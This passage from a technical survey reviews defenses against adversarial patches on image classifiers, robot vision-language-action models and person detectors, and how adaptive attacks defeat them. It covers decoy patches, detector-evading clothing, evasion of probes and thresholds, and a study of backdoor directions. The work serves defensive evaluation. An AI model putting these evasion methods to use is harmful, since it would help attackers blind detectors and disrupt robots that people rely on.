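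The patches behind the results in the table were made without regard to the defense. In an adaptive test, Chattopadhyay and colleagues optimized a patch to account for all three operations while keeping its JSD below the highest value found among clean tokens. Accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. For ViT-B on ImageNet, that would leave accuracy of at least about 65% if the 15% means percentage points, or 68% if it means a share of the baseline. This estimate is more relevant than the table's results, but they don't report the patch size, the number of optimization steps or the number of random draws per step.

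The JSD limit also weakened the attack without guaranteeing that patch tokens would avoid selection. A patch token just below the highest clean score can still rank in the top two, and is even more likely to rank in the top eight. An attack that ignored the score and averaged over the random operations could have done more damage.

STRAP-ViT's comparison with PatchCleanser is misleading for a different reason. It compares STRAP-ViT's 78.8% accuracy under one non-adaptive attack with PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy.

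### Removing the real object

The most unusual tokens in a clean image often belong to its main object. If STRAP-ViT always selects a fixed number of tokens, it alters some of them even when no patch is present. Altering so few tokens reduces accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, where objects are usually large. On Caltech-101, another collection of object photographs, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The loss could be greater for a distant pedestrian who fills only two or three tokens. A threshold on the score would leave most clean images unchanged, but a patch scoring just below it would not be altered either.

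*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defense for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The defense measures how well the camera image agrees with the robot's internal sensing of its position. If the two disagree, it uses gradients to rank the image tokens by their contribution to the disagreement, then excludes the highest-ranked tokens from attention in every layer. Tokens showing the patch rank high, but so do tokens showing the robot, because the robot's appearance also strongly affects the measurement. A mask based only on the ranking could therefore hide the robot's arm. The defense excludes tokens gradually and measures the disagreement again after each step to detect when further masking no longer helps.

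### Missing a patch that looks ordinary

An attacker can also make the patch's tokens look less suspicious or make other tokens look more suspicious. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) takes the second approach, adding a decoy patch solely to attract attention. The original patch still causes the wrong prediction, while the decoy pushes other tokens to the top of the attention ranking. A defense that removes the highest-ranked tokens then removes the wrong ones.

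The decoy is optimized separately, so an attacker can add one to an existing patch without balancing damage against evasion. In tests on ImageNet with several vision transformers, decoys drew attention away from the real patch while the attack kept much of its effect. Removing more tokens might reach the real patch, but it would also remove more of the scene. PatchCensor's masks do not depend on attention rankings, so a decoy cannot change where they fall. But its guarantee assumes that the attack occupies a single region, and a mask that excludes the real patch may leave the decoy in place.

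## Suppressing learned features that respond to a patch

Removing a token discards everything it represents, and clipping shortens a whole feature vector, including the parts that describe the real scene. A more selective defense finds a direction in activation space that responds to patches and removes only that part of each vector. If h is an activation vector and d is a direction of length 1, then

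h' = h − (h · d) d

has no component along d and is otherwise unchanged. For example, let h be (3, 4) and let d point along the first axis. Removing d gives (0, 4), while clipping the norm from 5 to 2.5 gives (1.5, 2). The length of h doesn't matter here, so this method could also act on a patch whose feature norms are normal. However, the defender has to know the right direction, and any useful information along it is lost too.

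### Finding the direction

The clearest evidence that one direction in a network's activations can carry its response to a pattern comes from backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone alters the training images so that the model learns to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small square. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between images with the trigger and the same images without it. They then removed the resulting direction from the model's weights. Across 33 models, the attack's average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

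Adversarial patches are a harder case. Karayalçin and colleagues knew the trigger, and each model had been trained to respond to it. An ordinary model has not been trained to respond to patches, so the defender must search for a feature that happens to do so.

A sparse autoencoder helps with this search. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps as

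z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where φ sets most entries of z to zero and training brings ĥ close to h. Feature j has an activation z_j and a direction d_j, which is column j of W_dec, so a defense can subtract z_j d_j and leave the other features alone.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations, h, as input. It multiplies h by a learned weight vector, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that a patch is in view. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs labeled examples for training.

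### Detect and Suppress

*Detect and Suppress* uses both tools to protect vision-language-action models, which control robots. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues tested two of these models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Their main attack, UADA, optimizes a universal patch to push the robot's actions away from the correct ones. In the main tests, the patch was visible for only 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames each.

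They built the defense in four steps:

1. Record the model's token vectors during clean runs, average them over all tokens at each time step, and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages for each candidate layer.
2. Switch the patch on and off at random times during ten more runs, and choose the feature whose activation tracks the patch most consistently.
3. Train a linear probe to detect the patch, at the same layer as that feature or an earlier one, with a threshold that flags at most 2% of clean frames.
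4. Whenever the probe fires, subtract part of the chosen feature from every token.

The last step changes the vector h_r of token r to

h̃_r = h_r − g λ z d

Here z is the activation of the chosen feature and d is its direction. The gate g is 1 if the probe fires and 0 otherwise, and λ is the strength of the intervention. A λ of 1 would subtract the feature's full contribution, but Horiba and colleagues found that weaker settings worked better. Their main tests used values from 0.2 to 0.3, which only weaken the feature.

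One reason may be that z is computed from the average over all tokens, and the defense subtracts the same amount from each. Suppose the patch's token has 8 units of the feature and three clean tokens have none. The average is 2, so full suppression leaves 6 units in the patch's token and pushes the clean tokens to −2. Attention in a real model has already spread information between tokens, so the contrast is smaller, but strong suppression could still disturb the clean tokens.

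### Success rates with and without the patch

The table shows how often the robot completed its task. "Always on" means suppression without a probe, and "perfect detection" means suppression exactly when the patch is visible.

| Model | Patch visible | No defense | Defense | Always on | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Never | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% | not applicable |
| π0.5 | 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% | 52.2% |
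| π0.5 | 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| π0.5 | Always | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA | Never | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% | not applicable |
| SmolVLA | 3 intervals | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |
| SmolVLA | 10 intervals | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA | Always | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The largest gain was 6.4 points, for π0.5 with ten intervals, which is less than a quarter of the 28.4 points by which the patch had lowered the rate. The other gains under intermittent attack were between 1.0 and 2.4 points. With 500 runs per setting, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such rates by two or three points, so only the largest gain is clearly bigger than chance variation.

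The main weakness seems to be the suppression itself, not the probe. On π0.5, the probe flagged 82% to 85% of the frames with a patch and fewer than 1% of those without, and perfect detection helped little more than the probe did.

The probe matters more for clean performance. With no patch present, constant suppression lowered π0.5's performance by 19 points and SmolVLA's by 22, while the full defense did not lower π0.5's and lowered SmolVLA's by 4.8. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can mistake a cat for a goose if the word "goose" is written on the picture. They suppressed the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that respond to such text. In one version, suppressing a head only when its output was unusually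 large reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also protected the model less. On one benchmark, accuracy under attack was 45.6% with no defense, 82.4% with constant suppression and 76.8% with conditional suppression.

### Patches that stay in view

The defense failed when the patch stayed in view, as a patch printed and left on a table normally would. It lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%, and to 7.4% with perfect detection, so a better probe would not help. The chosen feature tracks the patch, but much of the patch's effect on the robot's actions probably passes through other features. A patch that appears only intermittently leaves the robot clean frames in which to recover.

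Suppressing one feature may not be enough. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also defended CLIP against written words, but suppressed 495 of 49,152 features. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points.

Editing the image can work against a patch that never leaves the view. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested this with UADA patches on OpenVLA, another robot model. Their defense finds regions that keep attracting attention for reasons the robot's own arm doesn't explain. It tries edits such as blurring or filling in the region, and prioritizes those that most reduce the attention there. Over 40 tasks, the success rate under attack rose from 0% to 52.9%, while clean success fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those in *Detect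 and Suppress*, because the model and most of the tasks differ. The patches were also made in advance, so this was not an adaptive attack.

Horiba and colleagues' UADA patches were also far from the most damaging images. An ordinary, unoptimized picture of a robot gripper lowered π0.5's success rate to 4.4% with ten intervals, compared with 26.0% for the UADA patch. The defense's best result was to raise the rate to 33.6%, using a probe trained on the gripper picture.

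### Concept-based masking

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses learned directions to decide which pixels to blur. The method needs no examples of patches. It uses CRAFT, a technique for explaining classifiers. CRAFT collects images that the classifier assigns to one class and splits their activations into a few nonnegative components called concepts. Each concept has a direction in activation space and a map of where it occurs in an image. The method then ranks the concepts by Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the prediction comes from varying each concept.

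For a new image, the defense takes the two most important concepts of the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. Suppose a patch on a photograph of a church makes the classifier predict "golf ball". The defense blurs the regions where the golf ball concepts are most active, which should include the patch. In a clean photograph, it blurs the most typical parts of the real object, so the classifier has to recognize the object from the rest.

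Mehrotra and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the ten-class ImageNette dataset. They measured robust accuracy only on images where the patch had fooled the network, so it is 0% by definition without a defense.

| Defense | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

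These results are strong for a method that doesn't need to know the patch's size, but the comparison with PatchCleanser favors concept-based masking. Mehrotra and colleagues reduced PatchCleanser's masks from six to three, so each mask had to hide more of the image. PatchCleanser also offers a guarantee for certified images, which concept-based masking does not. The reported figures are identical to one row of the tuning results, so they probably chose the settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation.

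The share of blurred pixels has a large effect on accuracy. Blurring 2% per concept instead of 5% raised clean accuracy to 99.6% but lowered robust accuracy against 3% patches to 52.1%. Results for 1% and 2% were almost the same, as were 3% and 4%, and so on up to 10%. A 7 × 7 concept map would produce this pattern, since each of its 49 cells covers about 2% of the image. The 5% setting probably means three cells per concept, or at most six in total.

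### Patches optimized against these defenses

Neither paper tests its defense against an adaptive attack. Horiba and colleagues optimized the UADA patches against the undefended robot models and left unseen attacks to future work. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the concept activations but do not test this.

An attacker could try to evade the probe in *Detect and Suppress* by adding the probe's output to the patch's objective and keeping it below the threshold. The probe is differentiable, which makes the gradient easy to compute. Its output also depends on only one weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in π0.5's averaged vector, so the vector can change in many ways without affecting the output. A patch cannot produce all of these changes, so only a test could show how much damage it could do while evading the probe.

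The probe's response to other patches suggests that it learned to detect a texture. After training on UADA patches, it flagged all frames with a random-noise patch, but only 5.7% of those with a white patch and 2.2% of those with a black one. An attacker could exploit this without any optimization by leaving a noise pattern in view. The probe would keep triggering suppression, and constant suppression alone lowered π0.5's clean success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%.

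An attacker could also let the probe fire and cause harm through features that the defense doesn't suppress. Magnitude-based defenses may be harder to evade this way, because a small patch often needs large activations to outweigh the rest of the image. But a patch may not need the particular feature that Horiba and colleagues suppress, since a feature can track a patch perfectly without causing the harm.

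Related experiments suggest that avoiding a known feature is feasible, although none of them used adversarial patches:

- Karayalçin and colleagues attacked backdoored models with faint noise. When the backdoor's trigger was a patch, noise that led to the trigger's class mostly did not use the trigger's direction. The similarity rose only in the last layers, where it probably reflected the predicted class.
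- *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) selected 256 features that responded to one noise attack and used them to detect two newer ones. At the layer that passes visual information to the language model, they caught only 28% to 58% of the attacked images. Features from the first vision layer caught 83% to 98%, so a probe placed earlier might generalize better.
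- Li and colleagues changed a single token in prompts to language models and switched off about 90% of the features they targeted. Linear probes on the model's own activations still recognized the prompt's topic or tone almost as often as before. But the attack targeted the features and not the probes, so this does not show that a probe would withstand a direct attack.

An attacker could evade concept-based masking with a patch that changes the prediction while the strongest concept activity lies elsewhere. The patch could rely on lower-ranked concepts, or a second patch could imitate the top concepts so that the blur covers it instead, like the decoys that mislead attention-based defenses. A large patch might succeed through size alone. A patch covering 10% of a 224 × 224 image is 71 pixels wide and touches at least nine cells of a 7 × 7 map, so blurring six cells would leave part of it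 visible. Mehrotra and colleagues tested patches covering at most 3% of the image.

An attacker who can tamper with the defender's reference images could target the concepts themselves. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) altered the example images that define a concept and changed how important the concept appeared for a class. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) showed a similar weakness in methods that find a concept's direction by contrasting examples of the concept with other images. The choice of those other images can strongly change the direction. CRAFT doesn't use contrasting images, but it still derives its concepts from images that the defender has to trust.

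## Tests with attacks optimized against the defenses

Two independent studies from 2025 tested activation defenses on person detectors, and their conclusions seem to conflict, but they had no activation defense in common. Zhang and colleagues found that clothes with an optimized pattern defeated all nine defenses they tried, including feature norm clipping (FNC) and APE, which clips outliers within a suspicious region. Zheng and colleagues tested Z-Mask and described it as relatively robust to adaptive attacks.

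### Enlarging the patch

Zhang and colleagues began with FNC because its clipping rule does not depend on the size of the patch. They pasted a square patch onto every person in the Inria photographs. They started at the standard size, with sides one fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box, and lengthened the sides in steps to 1.5 times that. On a person whose box is three times as tall as it is wide, this raises the patch's share of the box from 13% to 30%.

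The attack minimized the highest detection score in each image. The attacker optimized non-adaptive patches against the undefended Faster R-CNN and adaptive patches against the same detector with FNC layers. At the standard size, the defended detector's AP for people stayed above 53% against every patch, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. Clipping therefore gave some protection even against an attacker who knew about it.

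AP under adaptive patches fell quickly as the patches grew. At 1.5 times the standard side length, it no longer differed significantly from the undefended detector's AP. Under non-adaptive patches, AP stayed above 60% across the whole size range, so testing only with those would have suggested that FNC works well against large patches.

Zhang and colleagues gave every patch the same resolution, 300 × 300 pixels, so that the attacker always had the same number of values to adjust. This only partly isolates the effect of area. Their detectors take 416 × 416 pixel images, in which a standard patch is at most 118 pixels wide and the largest patch is at most 176. The larger patch loses less detail when it is shrunk to fit, so the attacker gains usable detail as well as area.

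### Clothing as a very large patch

A board big enough to defeat FNC would be awkward to carry, so Zhang and colleagues put the attack on clothes instead. They rendered a three-dimensional human figure from different angles in front of photographs and optimized the colors of its shirt and trousers. As a control, they put a random pattern on the same clothes. The table gives the AP for people on Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a single-stage detector.

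| Defense | Faster R-CNN, random | Faster R-CNN, optimized | FCOS, random | FCOS, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52% | 0.03% | 63.67% | 0.05% |
| FNC (adaptive attack) | 89.05% | 0.91% | 74.40% | 0.15% |
| APE | 88.31% | 0.05% | 63.01% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training (adaptive attack) | 93.72% | 5.97% | 91.56% | 5.24% |

In these tests of single defenses, only FNC and adversarial training faced an adaptive attack. The pattern made for the undefended Faster R-CNN had already defeated the other seven. Against that pattern, adversarial training had the highest AP of the nine defenses, 62.65%, even though it had prepared the detector for faint noise and not for patches. FNC was second at 7.59%. The table shows that all nine fail, but its scores can't be used to rank them, because FNC's 0.91% comes from a harder test than APE's 0.05%.

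A pattern optimized against one defense does not necessarily defeat another. Clothes optimized against the adversarially trained detector lowered AP to 4.40% for the undefended detector but only to 22.30% for the detector with FNC. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimized a single pattern jointly against the undefended detector, the detector with FNC and the adversarially trained detector. This pattern lowered AP to 3.71% with FNC and 11.08% with adversarial training. It also lowered AP to 0.36% with APE, which the optimization had not included.

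*PBCAT* (2025) presents a form of adversarial training on images with patches. In its comparison, which included defenses that filter outlying features, adaptive adversarial textures broke every defense that did not use adversarial training.

### Printed clothes

Zhang and colleagues had four of the patterns printed and sewn into shirts and trousers. Two actors wore each outfit and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Faster R-CNN, so lower numbers are better for the defense.

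| Defense | Outfit made for undefended detector | Outfit made for adversarial training | Outfit made for FNC | Outfit made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |

The outfit made for all three succeeded on at least 64.84% of the frames against each of the nine defenses. It succeeded on 98.44% against FNC and 96.09% against the undefended detector. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test used 128 frames. The difference would then be three frames, which is not good evidence that clipping makes the attack more successful.

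FNC clearly helped against only one outfit, the one made for adversarial training, lowering the attack's success rate by 21 points. APE never lowered the rate by more than four points. These rates may not reflect a partial recovery, because they exclude boxes with confidence below 0.5, while AP also includes less confident boxes.

The defenses did best when the camera saw the actors from the side. Zhang and colleagues think this is because less of the pattern is visible from that angle. From the front, the outfit made for all three succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense. Its success rates against most defenses fell with distance, but averaged over all viewing angles, they stayed above 20% at every distance tested.

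### Z-Mask on eleven detectors

Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches. Most were hiding patches, which they pasted onto every person in the test images. In the main comparison, the attacker had optimized these patches against detectors without a defense. The table gives results for six of the detectors and for all eleven together. "Worst patch" is Z-Mask's AP against the patch that lowered it most.

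| Detector | No defense | Z-Mask | Z-Mask, worst patch | Best defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 28.40% | 77.26% | 62.79% | 88.50% |
| YOLOv7 | 65.14% | 69.26% | 61.76% | 77.74% |
| SSD | 16.59% | 56.65% | 42.83% | 69.23% |
| RetinaNet | 25.84% | 51.00% | 24.81% | 82.75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.37% | 62.25% | 44.87% | 85.81% |
| DDETR | 4.56% | 30.73% | 6.43% | 66.88% |
| All eleven | 30.74% | 56.71% | 6.43% | 76.53% |

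Z-Mask nearly doubled the mean AP, but it recovered only about 42% of the AP that the patches had removed, and only one of the other eight defenses in this comparison had a lower mean. On images without patches, Z-Mask lowered the mean AP only slightly, from 92.70% to 90.99%, as Zheng and colleagues report in their appendix. They had initialized Z-Mask on the test sets of the benchmark's two image collections, which should have helped it, if anything.

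NutNet has the best overall result, 76.53%. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct clean images and masks the regions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

Z-Mask's lowest score was on DDETR, a transformer detector. This may be because attention lets even a small uncovered part of a patch affect distant tokens. Removing the patches was still possible, since the best defense on DDETR averaged 66.88%.

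These results are much weaker than those in the original tests of Z-Mask, where masking restored Faster R-CNN almost to its score with a random patch. The attacks' different goals may explain part of the gap. The digital patches in the original tests caused wrong labels, while most in the benchmark hid people, which requires less activation.

A test with an appearing attack, in which the detector mistakes a patch for a person, fits this explanation. Here AP counts patches reported as people, so lower is better. On YOLOv2, Z-Mask reduced the patch's AP from 35.43% to 6.50%, a drop of about 82%, whereas it recovered only about 46% of the AP that hiding patches had cost the same detector. But the test used a single patch, and on SSD, where that patch had hardly worked without a defense, Z-Mask raised its AP from 2.99% to 12.01%.

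With one, two and three patches, YOLOv3 defended by Z-Mask had an AP of 77.45%, 75.41% and 71.28%. The undefended detector's AP fell by a similar amount, so Z-Mask's advantage stayed between 44 and 46 points. Larger patches were a greater problem for the defenses in general. Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses located larger patches more accurately but protected the detectors less well. Even when a defense covers a large patch correctly, the detector has less of the person left to find.

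### How the benchmark attacked Z-Mask

In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared AP under ordinary patches with AP under adaptive ones. They concluded that Z-Mask is relatively robust because an attacker has to suppress the excess activation to get past it, which also makes the patch less harmful. Relatively robust here means that the adaptive attack does little more damage than the ordinary one, even if the ordinary one already does a lot.

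According to the appendix, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five of the defenses, including Z-Mask, and designed new attacks for the others. The Z-Mask test therefore independently repeats an attack chosen by the defense's own designers. As described earlier, that attack's evasion terms give little signal, and its weighted sum can miss good compromises.

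Similar caution applies to their other examples of robust defenses. PAD, which masks patches with the help of a large segmentation model, held up well because its gradients are hard to follow. DIFFender held up better than NutNet because its random steps make the attack harder to optimize. Both explanations are about how hard it is to find a good patch, and neither shows that no such patch exists.

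A result from the tests of SpaNN also suggests that the attacks designers use to test their own defenses can be too weak. Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimized patches to evade SpaNN and then tried them on other attack detectors. The patches lowered the detection rates of Jedi and the activation-based Themis well below the rates in those defenses' own adaptive tests, even though the researchers had not optimized the patches against either one.

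Part of that drop may be harmless. Themis raises an alarm only if covering a region changes the detector's output, so it tends to miss patches that do no damage. The patches optimized most heavily to evade Themis were also the least effective at hiding people, and the reported rates include patches that failed. A fairer comparison would count only the patches that still hid someone.

### Comparing the two studies

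The studies differ in nearly everything that affects the result of an adaptive test.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation defenses | FNC and APE | Z-Mask |
| Attacked area | A square patch, later a whole shirt and trousers | A patch on each person |
| Goal of the adaptive attack | Damage only | Damage, plus evading the mask or the alarm |
| Gradient | Directly through FNC, none through APE | Through Z-Mask's threshold functions, which flatten out |

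The goals differ because FNC does not flag patches, so the attacker can simply minimize detection scores through the clipping layers. Against Z-Mask, a patch that does maximum damage may trigger the mask and lose its effect, so the attacker has to balance doing damage with not triggering the mask.

Both studies tested four of the same defenses, which helps separate the effect of patch area from the effect of adapting the attack to the defense. None of the four works on activations. Jedi, NapGuard and local gradient smoothing appeared earlier, and SAC is a network trained to outline patches. In both columns of the next table, the attacker optimized the pattern against the undefended Faster R-CNN.

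| Defense | AP with patches (Zheng and colleagues) | AP with clothes (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37% | 0.03% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 80.55% | 0.87% |
| SAC | 65.78% | 0.43% |
| Jedi | 68.08% | 5.32% |
| NapGuard | 85.81% | 0.08% |

This drop occurred because the clothes are a much stronger attack, and the undefended detector's AP fell just as sharply. Knowledge of the defense cannot explain it, since the attacker had none in either case. The comparison isn't exact, because one study used photographs and the other used rendered figures, and because Zheng and colleagues changed local gradient smoothing to mask suspicious regions instead of smoothing them. Still, the differences are large enough that Z-Mask would probably also do badly against clothes, although neither study tested that.

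In Zhang and colleagues' tests of FNC, an attacker using the largest square patch had to know about the defense, since non-adaptive patches left AP above 60%. With clothes, the non-adaptive pattern already reduced AP to 7.59%, and adapting it lowered AP by only another seven points.

So the two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues show that clipping fails when a pattern covers enough of a person, while Zheng and colleagues show that one particular attack on Z-Mask did little more harm than ordinary patches. It is still unknown how Z-Mask would perform against an attack that covers a larger area, uses a better loss function, or does both.

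### Many moderate activations

The usual explanation for the effect of area is that a larger pattern can spread its influence, as in the 7 × 7 example, until its activations are no longer outliers that a defense could clip or mask.

Faster R-CNN typically converts each candidate box into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors before classifying it. A patch that covers 13% of the box would control about six of the 49 positions, and one that covers 30% would control about 15. If the detector simply averaged the evidence, the smaller patch would need about 7.2 times the normal evidence at each position, and the larger one about 2.3 times. Clothes that fill half the box would need no more than the normal amount. In the earlier clipping example, the cap made no difference when the patch controlled 23 or more positions.

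This calculation is only an illustration. The detector processes the grid with trained layers instead of averaging it, and hiding patterns depend even less on large activations than they do in the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues found that AP with FNC falls as adaptive patches grow and drops nearly to zero with clothes. They did not measure the feature norms that the successful patterns produced, so the claim that these norms were moderate is an inference from the classifier analysis and from clipping no longer helping.

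Other explanations fit the same results:

- A larger patch raises the mean feature norm, and with it FNC's cap, so its vectors could still be very long.
- Clipping preserves the direction of a vector, so an adaptive patch may succeed by turning many vectors in a harmful direction, whatever their length.
- Clothes hide most of the person, so fewer undisturbed features remain for the detector to use.

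The last explanation fits the results for the non-adaptive clothes especially well. These clothes defeated APE completely and FNC almost completely, even though the attacker had no reason to keep their activations moderate.

An experiment could distinguish these accounts by measuring feature norms before the first clipping layer, using adaptive patches of each size. If spreading is the cause, the patch's norms should approach those of the surrounding scene as the patch grows. If the patch's norms stay far above the scene's, the rising cap or the direction of the vectors would be the better explanation.

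### Tests from 2026

APE had been tested only on patterns made for other detectors. A year later, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as the clothing study, tested it adaptively in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They optimized four kinds of pattern directly through APE on Faster R-CNN models, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training against faint noise. The table gives AP for people, which is about 96% for all four detectors on clean photographs.

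| Pattern | No defense | APE | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 36.99% | 47.96% | 55.46% | 58.28% |
| Larger patch on a T-shirt | 8.93% | 25.38% | 9.59% | 41.96% |
| Clothes with a repeating pattern | 0.21% | 0.80% | 29.08% | 35.64% |
| Camouflage clothes | 0.32% | 0.26% | 39.59% | 41.98% |

On the ordinary detector, APE gained 11 points against the square patch and 16 against the T-shirt patch, but less than one against clothes completely covered by the pattern. Its benefit therefore did not shrink steadily as the pattern's area grew. As in the 2025 study, the tests with clothes also differed from the others in using rendered figures instead of photographs.

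Against the T-shirt patch, combining APE with adversarial training worked much better than using either alone. The same was true of FNC and training on simulated patches in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier. Against clothes, nearly all of the protection came from adversarial training, and APE added between two and seven points.

The pattern was similar on FCOS with adversarial training. Adding APE raised AP from 30.54% to 58.85% against the square patch and from 7.17% to 27.39% against the T-shirt patch, but raised it by at most about three points against clothes.

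On YOLOv8, a third detector, AP under the T-shirt attack was 43.50% with adversarial training alone and 25.43% with APE added. AP was lower with seven of the eight defenses in that comparison, most of them by about the same amount. A more likely explanation than harm from APE is that the attack on the detector without an added defense stopped at a poor patch, so 43.50% overstates that detector's robustness.

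The attack on APE may also have been too weak. Once an activation exceeds APE's limit, raising it further changes nothing, so the gradient doesn't help the attacker adjust it. A better attack could lower the 47.96% for the square patch. The scores for clothes could hardly go lower. In videos of people wearing clothes printed to fool the undefended detector, APE raised AP only from 0.23% to 0.73% with the repeating pattern and from 5.94% to 9.80% with camouflage. Zhang and colleagues found no official code for APE and wrote their own version from the published description, which could also have affected its scores.

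The same 2026 paper contains a useful comparison of ways to attack a defense that relies on a threshold. Its own defense, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), blurs regions whose pixel contrast is unusually strong. ASD does not use activations, but like Z-Mask it intervenes only where a measurement exceeds a limit. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with square patches in three ways:

| Attack | AP with ASD | AP with ASD and adversarial training |
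|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient through the defended detector | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| Also penalize strong contrast | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| Allow only contrast too weak for ASD to notice | 58.78% | 92.71% |

On the ordinary detector, the fixed limit on contrast was 13 points more effective than the penalty. On the adversarially trained detector, the penalty was the most effective of the three attacks. Testing with only one attack would have overstated the robustness of one of the detectors. The adaptive attacks on Z-Mask used only penalties. A fixed-limit attack would optimize a patch to do as much damage as possible while keeping its excess activation just below Z-Mask's threshold.

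This 2026 comparison does not include FNC or Z-Mask. The comparison in *AntiStyler* (2026) covers nine other defenses for object detectors, but not FNC, Z-Mask or APE. AntiStyler masks parts of the image, but it finds them with the help of activations in the first four convolutional layers of VGG19. It uses these activations to compute Gram matrices. Each entry is calculated by multiplying two channels' activations at every position and adding up the products. Attacked regions produced larger Gram matrices than normal regions. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the squared feature norms, so this result is closely related to the measurements on ResNet-50. It also suggests that the strong response to patches is not limited to the network under attack, since the detectors in these tests were separate from VGG19.
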